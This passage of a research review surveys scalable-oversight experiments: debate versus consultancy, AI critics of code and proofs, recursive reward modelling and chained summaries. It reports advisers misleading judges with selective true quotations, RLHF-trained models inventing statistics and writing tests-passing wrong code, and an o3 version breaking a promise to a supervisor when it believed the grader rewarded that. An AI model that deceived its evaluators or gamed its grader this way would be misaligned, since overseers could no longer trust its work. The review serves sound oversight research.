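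Quoting can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. Kenton and colleagues found that models asked for a "quote" often copied out a character's speech instead of the passage that supported their answer, so the researchers asked for a "passage" instead. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. Some answers also depend on the overall meaning of a story. Khan and colleagues judged that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong.

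Even so, the quotations helped judges more than the arguments did. Khan and colleagues compared three versions of their set-up, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge: quotations alone, argument alone, and both together. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, and adding argument lowered it because free prose helped the wrong side more than the right one. Accuracy was lowest with argument alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The same pattern appeared in consultancy. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read, but 13 of the 16 human judges who replied to a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

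This is good evidence for the value of inspectable material, but it also limits what we can conclude from the experiments about more advanced AI. Kenton and colleagues doubt that such a convenient checker will exist for the problems that scalable oversight is meant to solve. If a model's advantage comes from knowledge absorbed in training or from better reasoning, there may be no text to search. Khan and colleagues expect other fields to need other tools, such as simulators for debates about mathematics. They argue that without some form of verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who can't see the real story couldn't tell.

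### Why a lone adviser can mislead with true quotations

Zhang and colleagues point out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy, so it matters why consultancy goes wrong.

A consultant with the wrong answer can quote real passages that seem to support it and leave out the one that refutes it. Khan and colleagues read every consultancy that their human judges got wrong. In 74% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. Judges often suspected that something was missing and asked about it, usually without success. Only 14% of the errors involved a judge going along with a consultant that had offered no plausible evidence. Michael and colleagues found the same failure to get key evidence in 52% of the mistakes in their human consultancies.

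A consultant that is hiding a contrary passage gives the judge much the same reply as one that has none to show, as with the program that may or may not have been tested.

More careful reasoning doesn't solve this, because reasoning can't supply a passage that the judge has never seen. Khan and colleagues had their AI judge consider each transcript several times and took the majority answer. This raised its accuracy in debate by 4 percentage points but slightly lowered it in consultancy. Stronger AI models were clearly better at judging debates but hardly better at judging consultancies.

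When Khan and colleagues chose the most persuasive of a larger number of arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The selection helped the side with the right answer more in debate, but helped the wrong side more in consultancy. These results are relevant to training because developers also select for persuasiveness when they reward a model for winning people's approval. They are only suggestive, though, since neither experiment trained models this way.

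In a debate, the opponent can quote a passage that the other side left out, but only if it finds that passage. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often overlooking one that would have settled the question. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, 46% of mistakes involved an honest debater who failed to present important evidence. So when debate fails, it is also often because the judge never sees the decisive passage, though here an opponent missed it rather than an adviser concealing it.

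#### How fair is the comparison?

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In the standard version, the researchers assign the consultant a right answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half. The consultant's verdict alone is therefore worthless, because a judge who always accepted it would score 50%. This setup cleanly tests whether evidence and argument can help when a verdict can't, but it doesn't test how evidence compares with the verdict of an adviser who is usually right.

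Kenton and colleagues came closer to that comparison by looking at cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have picked itself. On the questions with a hidden article, those answers were right 88% of the time, which is what a judge would have scored by accepting every one. They set up a matching form of debate, in which one debater argued for its own choice and the other opposed it. On the hidden-article questions, judges were more accurate overall with the consultant than with the debate.

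Judges were about as likely to believe a consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. Compared with consultancy, debate made them somewhat less likely to accept a right answer but much more likely to reject a wrong one. The better procedure therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm comes from approving an error. A consultant may be the better choice for someone using a reliable assistant for everyday questions, but it is a poor choice for someone who mainly wants to catch the assistant's mistakes, or whose approval will be used to train its next version.

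### Debate without a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested debate using pairs of statements, one true and one false, written for the test about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or merely supported exploratory research. Participants recruited online chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The test used no secret document and no quotation checker. The whole project, including several forms of group judgement, involved 507 human decisions.

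Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but there are reasons for caution. The researchers had made sure that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject, and the debate group happened to start below chance, which left it more room to improve. Even after reading the debate, its members were wrong more than 40% of the time. Participants who read a debate before a group discussion improved from 52% to 63%, but that gain wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

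AI judges showed no consistent benefit from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. The researchers also instructed some models beforehand to hold true or false beliefs about the subject. Two of the five stronger models then gained significantly from debate.

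Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. The stronger AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, while the human participants mostly hadn't. A debate could therefore tell those AI judges little new and might talk them out of a correct answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and people and AI models differ in many other ways. It also doesn't explain why the small model did so badly, since it presumably had more to learn than the others.

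The human result still matters because the participants could not check what the debaters told them. They knew only that a well-informed opponent had a chance to object.

### Is it the evidence or the opposition?

In a debate, unlike in unaided judgement, the judge gets material from the source and an opponent contests each side's case. The experiments suggest that for questions about texts the judge cannot read, most of the gain over unaided judgement comes from the material.

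The strongest sign of this is that AI judges did best with quotations and no argument. Rebuttals also added little. Debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's, so a judge who decides after one round has read no replies. Yet Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. If attacking the other side's argument were the main source of the benefit, later rounds should have helped.

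But the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation. Michael and colleagues' consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, while their debaters revealed only 3.5% between them, and judges were still 10 percentage points less accurate with the consultants. Those judges lacked evidence picked by someone with a reason to prove the consultant wrong. An opponent seems to help mainly by changing which passages the judge sees, and it can do this without replying to an argument. Khan and colleagues' version with quotations alone is close to a pure test of this, because it kept the two opposing sides and removed their prose. They ran it only with AI judges, so we don't know whether people would do equally well with two short lists of quotations.

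Having an opponent may also make unsupported claims more believable. Michael and colleagues think this is why their debaters quoted less than their consultants did. A consultant has to keep quoting because its word counts for little, whereas a debater can rely on the judge to believe a claim that the opponent fails to refute. The cat-and-dog game worked the same way, and the debates about supersonic flight may have too. But this works only if the opponent knows enough to object and the judge waits for the reply. In 25% of the human debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had stopped after the first round, before either debater could answer the other.

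## Critics that give the judge something to check

A judge who can see the whole problem and the whole answer can still miss an error because they don't know where to look. For example, a program may fail on one unusual input, and someone who reads every line may never think of that input.

A program is correct only if it gives the right output for every input the problem allows. There may be billions of allowed inputs, too many for a judge to try, but a single failing one shows that the program is incorrect. If a critic names a failing input, the judge only has to check whether the problem allows it, what the right output would be, and what the program outputs. The judge can do this without trusting the critic.

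A confirmed counterexample proves that a program is wrong, but the program may still be wrong if the critic's objection is mistaken or the critic finds nothing.

### Early experiments with written critiques

The 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues used summaries instead of programs. Participants had a passage and a short summary of one aspect of it, and they listed every fault they could find in the summary. Some also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw the critiques listed about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer.

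To test whether a longer list of faults just meant that people had accepted bad suggestions, Saunders and colleagues had some participants write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Other participants found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The writers of these summaries also judged whether each reported fault was real. They accepted 71% of the faults from people who had help and 73% from people who didn't, so the extra faults were mostly genuine. Most of the increase came from minor faults, though people also found more serious ones.

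Another result from the same study favours verdicts. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to judge whether an answer was flawed and to describe the flaw. The model seemed to detect flaws that its critiques left out, and there was no clear sign that this gap closed in larger models. A bare verdict from such a model therefore contains information missing from its critique. In Blackwell's terms, the verdict is not a garbling of the critique, so an ideal overseer would want both.

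Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that comments on programs written by other models. It caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, and evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

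People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but they reported fewer imaginary ones. They therefore helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, which is a real but modest benefit of being able to inspect the objections.

### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the fullest test of whether a critic helps a judge that can already see everything. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and argued for that position. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

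The baseline was a form of consultancy with no critic, in which the proposer defended its solution. The proposer never had to defend an assigned wrong answer, so this baseline is harder to beat than the usual consultancy.

The programming tasks were 976 competition problems, with hidden tests that checked whether each program was correct. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

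Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge that approves nearly everything. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 75% without having detected a single error. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. For each of the two labels, "right" and "wrong", there is an F1 score:

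F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the label "wrong", a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right solution that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong solution that it approves. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". The judge that approves everything has an F1 of 0.86 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.43. A judge that approves 70 of the 75 right solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones has an F1 of 0.90 for "right" and 0.67 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is about 0.78.

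The table shows how debate changed macro-F1, in points out of 100, and gives wrong approvals as a share of all problems. The last column shows how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done some checking itself, such as tracing the code or working out the rule.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Tasks | Gain from debate | Wrong approvals, consultancy → debate | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
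|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

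In the first three pairs, the critic made the judge much less likely to approve a wrong solution and hardly changed how often it rejected a correct one. This matters when a developer uses the judge's verdicts as training rewards, because approving a wrong solution then rewards bad work. In the last two pairs, the differences were too small to distinguish from zero, though a gain of a few points could have gone undetected.

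The gain in the first pair is partly due to the instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through the code independently. This seems to have led the smaller judge to reject good programs when it had no critic. When Elasky and colleagues removed the warnings, its score in consultancy rose from 69 to 77, while its score in debate barely changed, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. Replacing the judge with the same large model that served as critic cut the gain to 3.3 points under the original prompt. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

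The judge's score with a debate stayed between 83 and 85 across all four versions. A weaker judge, or one with a worse prompt, did almost as well as a better one when it had a critic.

### What the critic has to bring

Models are often better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this isn't enough to make a critic useful. All the critics in this study had that advantage, including the two that didn't help. Elasky and colleagues found that the gains tracked how much better the critic was at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the problem and the bare solution. For the larger Qwen pair, the critic's macro-F1 was about 86, based on their counts, compared with 66 for the judge. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge or slightly worse.

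In the three successful pairs, judges ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score, so an overseer who ignored the arguments and copied the critic's "agree" or "disagree" would have done about as well. The experiment had no condition in which the judge received only that label, so we can't tell whether the objections helped more than the label alone would have. The experiment does show that a critic can raise a weaker judge to roughly the critic's own level.

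Rebuttals didn't measurably help the judge. Elasky and colleagues ran a shorter version of the debate in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The same pattern appeared in debates about stories the judge couldn't read. Extra text from the proposer's side didn't make up for the lack of a critic. On the programming tasks, adding a second, independent consultant didn't clearly help one Qwen judge and made the other worse.

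The judges also had to check what the critics said. In the two failing pairs, judges did much less work of their own once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 31% in full debates and 16% when it saw just the critic's opening. Elasky and colleagues say these judges treated the critic's statement as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to verify.

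The form of the critic's opening may have contributed to this. In the one gpt-oss debate that Elasky and colleagues print in full, the critic opens with only the decision "DISAGREE" and gives no reasons. In another debate, the Qwen critic opens by listing five inputs and tracing the program on each. If the gpt-oss example is typical, the judge that checked least had received little more than a verdict.

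The gpt-oss judge was about as accurate when it checked less, probably because it was relying on a critic about as good as itself instead of its own judgement. Such a judge would make more mistakes with a worse or dishonest critic.

The study has only five pairs, and both failures involved a poor critic and a passive judge, so it can't separate the two causes. The checking rates also come from an AI model that read samples of the transcripts, and no person has verified its labels. But the drop from 82% to 16% is too large for small inconsistencies in the labelling to explain.

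### Two debates in detail

Elasky and colleagues illustrate success with a programming problem about trees, meaning diagrams of points that branch from a single root. A point's subtree size is the number of points on the branch that starts there, including the point itself. Given two numbers, n and s, the program must build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s, or answer "No" if that is impossible.

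The sum is smallest when all the other points are attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has size n and each of the other n − 1 points has a subtree of size 1, so the sum is 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected a sum s as too small only when s was less than n, so for three points it accepted 3 and 4, even though the smallest possible sum is 5.

When the judge saw only the solution, it traced the sample inputs and one very small case, found no problem and approved the program. In the full debate, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program printed "Yes" and a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5 instead of 3. This proves the program is wrong, and anyone who understands the problem can check it in a minute.

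In the summary of their work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with pointing out the lower bound and a failing case. In the printed transcript, however, the critic's stated position was that the program was correct, and it listed n = 2 and s = 2, which is impossible, as a passing input. During its first speech, it worked out that the minimum was 2n − 1 and realised that the program might fail on this input, but it kept defending the program because its instructions told it not to change its position. The judge still found the fault, cited the critic's incorrect trace of n = 2 and s = 2, and ruled that both the program and the critic were wrong.

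So the critic may have helped by making a specific false claim. Its trace drew attention to very small sums, where the flaw was, and was precise enough for the judge to refute. A single transcript can't establish that this is why the judge looked there. It does show a drawback of making critics stick to a position, since this one had found the decisive objection and argued against it.

The example of failure comes from the gpt-oss pair. Given a circle of radius n around the origin of an infinite square grid, the program has to print the smallest number of grid points that must be blocked so that no path of unit steps leads from inside the circle to outside it. The sample answers for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 8 and 16. The proposer's program rounded n up to the nearest power of two and multiplied the result by four. This matches all three samples, but the program failed the hidden tests.

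In one example from Elasky and colleagues, the judge was right to reject the critic's objection. The critic objected that the program prints 0 for n = 0, when the right answer is 1. The judge replied that the program has a special case that prints 1 for n = 0, and approved it with 99% confidence. The program in the full transcript contains that special case. The critic had described a different program, one that prints four times n. Elasky and colleagues, however, present the example as a judge ignoring a correct objection and imagining a line of code.

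The judge wrongly approved the program anyway. The program first fails at n = 4, where it prints 16 instead of 20. (Twenty points in the circle have a neighbour outside it, and each can be paired with a different outside neighbour, so at least 20 blocks are needed.) Nobody in the debate tried that input. The judge did try n = 10 and recorded the expected answer as 64, which matches the program's output, but the right answer is 56. It seems to have taken 64 from the formula the proposer claimed to have proved, and so to have checked the program against the proposer's own account of what it should do.

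The judge still fails to check here, though for a different reason from the one Elasky and colleagues give. A judge can go through a table of inputs and outputs without testing anything if the expected outputs come from the party whose work is in question. Elasky and colleagues found the same habit in the logic puzzles, where at least 89% of wrong approvals came from judges who had adopted the proposer's rule and checked the grid against it.

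### Invented faults

Critics in this study missed flaws more often than they invented them. They endorsed a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of all cases, and objected to a correct one in under 2% of the logic puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programming problems.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of task differ in how easily a false objection can pass. An invented rule for a logic puzzle has to fit several worked examples that the judge can see. A false trace of a program looks much like a true one unless the judge repeats the trace or, like some automated verifiers, runs the code. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program but left out a step that reduces a counter, and so concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace.

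Judges can invent faults too. In another debate both the proposer and the critic said, correctly, that a program worked. The judge overruled them, citing a bug that the preceding line of code prevented. The judge had instructions to look for its own counterexample, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that this encouraged it to make one up.

Even a real test failure can mislead the judge if the test is wrong. While preparing another set of programming tasks, BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues used AI models to review all 1,140 tasks and found at least one quality problem in 57% of them. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the test required nine. A critic who accurately reported that a ten-day answer failed this test would mislead the judge about whether the program was correct.

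In a small experiment from September 2026, Tanveer looked more closely at the effects of false objections (*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*). One model answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems, 52 of them correctly. Other models reviewed the answers, and whenever a reviewer rejected one, the first model had one chance to revise it in response to the criticism.

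When the model reviewed its own work, it rejected 85% of its wrong answers but also 18 of its 52 right ones. A reviewer from a different model family rejected 56% of the wrong answers and one right answer. After revision, the number of correct answers rose from 52 to 64 with the outside reviewer and to 58 with self-review, though the self-review increase could be due to chance. These figures make the outside reviewer look slightly less prone to rejecting right answers than it was, because 16% of its reviews did not arrive in readable form and Tanveer counted those as approvals.

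Some of the self-reviewer's objections relied on fabricated justifications. In one problem, the right answer was 17 circles. The review called the reasoning flawed and cited a theorem about nine points on a circle, which didn't support that conclusion. In response, the first model changed its answer to 7. In another problem, about how many bishops fit on a chessboard with at most three on any diagonal, the review used a general formula without proof. The formula gives 42, but the right answer is 38.

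Tanveer picked these examples for their clarity and doesn't report how common such fabrications were, but the examples show how an explanation can imitate evidence. The bishop formula looks like something an overseer could use, but applying it to the original problem only repeats the reviewer's verdict. Testing it on a smaller board is more informative, because on a three-by-three board with up to three bishops per diagonal, the formula gives 12 bishops for only nine squares.

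Of the 18 false rejections, 15 did no harm because the first model kept its original answer. In the other three, it followed the criticism and changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Ignoring critics protects a model from bad objections but also makes it miss good ones. In nine other cases, self-review rejected a wrong answer and the first model left it unchanged.

### Having the advisers settle the dispute

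A judge who struggles to evaluate two opposing arguments might do better if the advisers first worked out what they really disagree about. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Two AI advisers begin with different answers. In each of up to five rounds, they identify the crux, the specific premise or step behind their disagreement, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. If they still disagree at the end, the judge should at least face a narrower question than the original.

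Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, many of them at postgraduate level, on which two advisers had disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were small models that answered only about 20% of these questions correctly without help. The averages across two pairs of advisers and two judges were:

| What the judge had | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
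| A debate between the advisers | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. But always adopting the stronger adviser's initial answer would have scored 64.6%, slightly better than any of the procedures. The discussion would therefore not have helped an overseer who knew which adviser was stronger, though an overseer may not know that.

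The judges also seldom had a narrowed dispute to resolve. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge whose behaviour Jiang and colleagues report in detail adopted the agreed answer in all but 2 of 607. That judge faced a remaining disagreement only 12 times. Because the judge almost always received a joint verdict, the experiment tests whether two advisers can talk each other into the right answer. It provides very little evidence on whether isolating a crux makes a judge's task easier.

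The quality of that verdict depended on the advisers. Judges advised by GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the pair that was better at being confident when right, were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 46.3% in debate. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse on the hardest questions, which came from Humanity's Last Exam. Judges who saw their discussions were right about 38% of the time, while those who read two separate arguments were right about 57% of the time. The advisers had often agreed on the wrong answer, which left the judge without a case for the right one.

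More capable judges did slightly better with debate than with disagreement resolution. This is plausible, because a judge who can evaluate the arguments loses something when the advisers resolve their disagreement first. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth, so their results don't cover advisers who share an interest in a wrong answer.

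## What is lost when verdicts pass up a chain of assistants

In debate and critique, the overseer hears directly from models that examined the work. Larger jobs may need many assistants, some of them checking material that other assistants have already condensed or judged, so the overseer decides from reports about other reports.

### How recursive reward modelling works

Leike and colleagues start from ordinary reward modelling, with one user's ratings as the training data for the reward model. This breaks down when the user can't judge the outputs. In one of their examples, the user wants an agent to write a fantasy novel but can't afford to read and assess every draft. The recursive version would go roughly like this:

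1. The user trains assistants for narrower jobs, such as summarising a plot, by ordinary reward modelling.
2. The novel-writing agent produces drafts, and the assistants report on each one.
3. The user rates the drafts with the help of these reports.
4. A reward model learns to predict those ratings, and reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely) trains the novel-writing agent on its scores.
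5. For harder tasks, the user repeats the process with help from agents trained in earlier rounds.

With each round, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the detail to assistants.

The scheme assumes that evaluating work is usually easier than doing it. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed route. Leike and colleagues acknowledge an exception for yes-or-no questions. If an assistant says only "yes, there is such a route", the user has to solve the original problem to check the answer. They say the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which here could be the route itself.

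This exception matters for oversight because most verdicts answer yes-or-no questions. When an assistant returns only verdicts, its user can't easily evaluate its work, which is the problem the recursion was meant to solve.

Leike and colleagues' second example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. They don't specify what the assistants' reports would look like, so the middle column of this table gives plausible versions.

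| Assistant's job | What the user might receive | Material or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Check the novel's spelling and grammar | A list of errors and where they occur | Material the user can inspect |
| Summarise the plot or the character development | A page of text | Condensed material, which the user must trust unless they can look up the chapters |
| Assess the flow of the prose | "Reads well" | Judgement |
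| Review whether the experiments were done correctly | "Yes" | Judgement, unless the logs come with it |
| Review whether the paper is novel | "Yes" | Judgement, unless it names the closest earlier work |

The assistants' jobs also have to cover every aspect of the novel. If no assistant looks at some aspect, training can push it in any direction without lowering the agent's score. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits.

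### How errors build up

Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by an assistant would lead to larger ones further up. Even rare mistakes can add up. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 50 lower-level verdicts are all right, and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Raising it to 90% would require cutting each verdict's error rate to about 0.2%.

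Spot checks don't help much. If one of the 50 verdicts is wrong and the overseer checks five at random, they will find it 10% of the time. For a 90% chance, they would have to check 45. (Computer scientists can encode some computations so that a few random checks reliably expose an error, but an ordinary list of verdicts isn't like that.)

If another assistant objects to a specific verdict, say verdict 37, the overseer needs to check only that one. An overseer with time for five checks can therefore tolerate four false alarms and still have one check left. But this works only if the chain has kept the material behind the disputed verdict. Otherwise the overseer can only ask for another verdict.

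Real assistants' errors will probably be correlated, especially if the assistants are copies of one model. More conclusions would then be error-free, but the faulty ones would tend to contain several errors, and another copy might well miss them too.

A chain of verdicts can also lose information even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's accounts are fraudulent. Five assistants each read one ledger, and each finds a small irregularity that is twice as likely in fraudulent accounts as in honest ones. A single irregularity raises the chance of fraud only to 18%, so each assistant reasonably reports "probably honest". Someone who saw all five irregularities would put the chance at 78%, provided they arose independently. A supervisor could work this out from five calibrated reports of "18%", but not from five reports of "probably honest".

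### Summarising books from summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar chain, built at OpenAI, that passed up summaries rather than bare verdicts or original evidence. The model, GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. To train it, people wrote example summaries and chose the better summary from pairs the model had written.

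At the bottom level, these evaluators saw the passage and summaries of what came before it. At every higher level, they saw only summaries, and Wu and colleagues told them to judge the new summary against those instead of against the book. For the final test, however, two people read each of 40 recent books in full and then rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

The best model's summaries received a 6 a little over 5% of the time and a 5 over 15% of the time, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Scores for whole books were also lower than scores for any of the separate steps, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level. However, the final readers applied a tougher standard because they knew what was in the book.

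In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model, which lacked the wider context, wrongly summarised this as a marriage proposal. An evaluator one level up who saw only that summary would have had no reason to doubt it. Wu and colleagues also describe a loss like the one in the fraud example. Signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even if together they are a major theme of the book.

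They considered letting evaluators consult the original text when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, which they thought might have reduced the buildup of errors. They didn't try it, partly because GPT-3 could take in only a short text at a time and partly because it would have made the evaluators' job harder. Newer models can take in far longer texts, so the first reason matters less today.

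Working from summaries instead of the original text still saves evaluators a lot of time. Reading a whole book took an evaluator more than 12 hours, over 50 times as long as judging or writing one of the smaller summaries. But the chain records which passages each summary came from, so someone who doubts an isolated fact can trace it back to the text without reading the rest.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

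A year earlier, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organisation Ought (2020) had tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only part of it. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Some judges then decided whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Others decided whether the subclaims, which they had to assume were true, supported the main claim. The procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

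Judges who saw only the main claim could do no more than guess. With the full arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. A simpler version, with quotations attached directly to the main claim, reached 65%, but the experiment was too small to show a difference between them. Both figures are also inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-off for passing a step after seeing the data. With other cut-offs, accuracy fell as low as 55%.

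Requiring every step to pass keeps out false claims, but it makes wrongful rejections add up. If judges wrongly reject one valid step in ten, an argument with four valid steps will fail about a third of the time.

Ought also examined the false claims that got through under a more lenient cut-off. In eight of nine cases, judges hadn't noticed that a crucial piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. Rebuttals could consist only of quotations, so there was no way to point out that the link to politics was missing. A one-line written objection would have been more useful than more text from the source, and Ought proposed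 allowing such objections in future.

### What training on approval teaches

In recursive reward modelling, evaluators' ratings also help train the next agent. If evaluators can't distinguish a right answer from a convincing wrong one, training rewards both equally, and it rewards a convincing wrong answer more than a poorly argued right one. The agent will then probably learn to give convincing answers rather than correct ones, if that is easier to learn.

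Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported this effect in small models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward model of human judgements.) Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed people's judgements considerably:

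| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

These evaluators had enough evidence in principle. For the questions, they had the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, but only three minutes to use it. The trained model sometimes invented statistics that evaluators found persuasive, and sometimes quoted real text selectively. A quotation checker like the one in Khan and colleagues' debates would catch only invented quotations. For the programs, evaluators had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote.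 The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators depended more on those tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the set-up probably exaggerated the effect. The reward models for the questions never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The model answering the questions usually received only the beginning of the passage, and in about 86% to 88% of cases this didn't contain enough information to find the answer.

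The researchers repeated the training for one of the two question settings, this time giving both models the full passage, using a newer base model and making some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage clearly mattered a lot, but because both models regained it at once, we can't tell how much of the gain came from a better-informed reward model and how much from the other model being able to read the story. The researchers didn't repeat the human evaluations, so the effect on people's judgement in the corrected set-up remains untested.

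*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. If so, the original experiment is best read as a test of training when the evaluator can't use the evidence, not as a test of human feedback in general.

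#### Learning what the grader wants

A model might also learn to work out what its grader (whatever scores its outputs) rewards. This is hard to detect, because when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these two aims by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

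They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before seeing any of the documents, so the larger change was the drop in broken promises when it believed honesty would score well.

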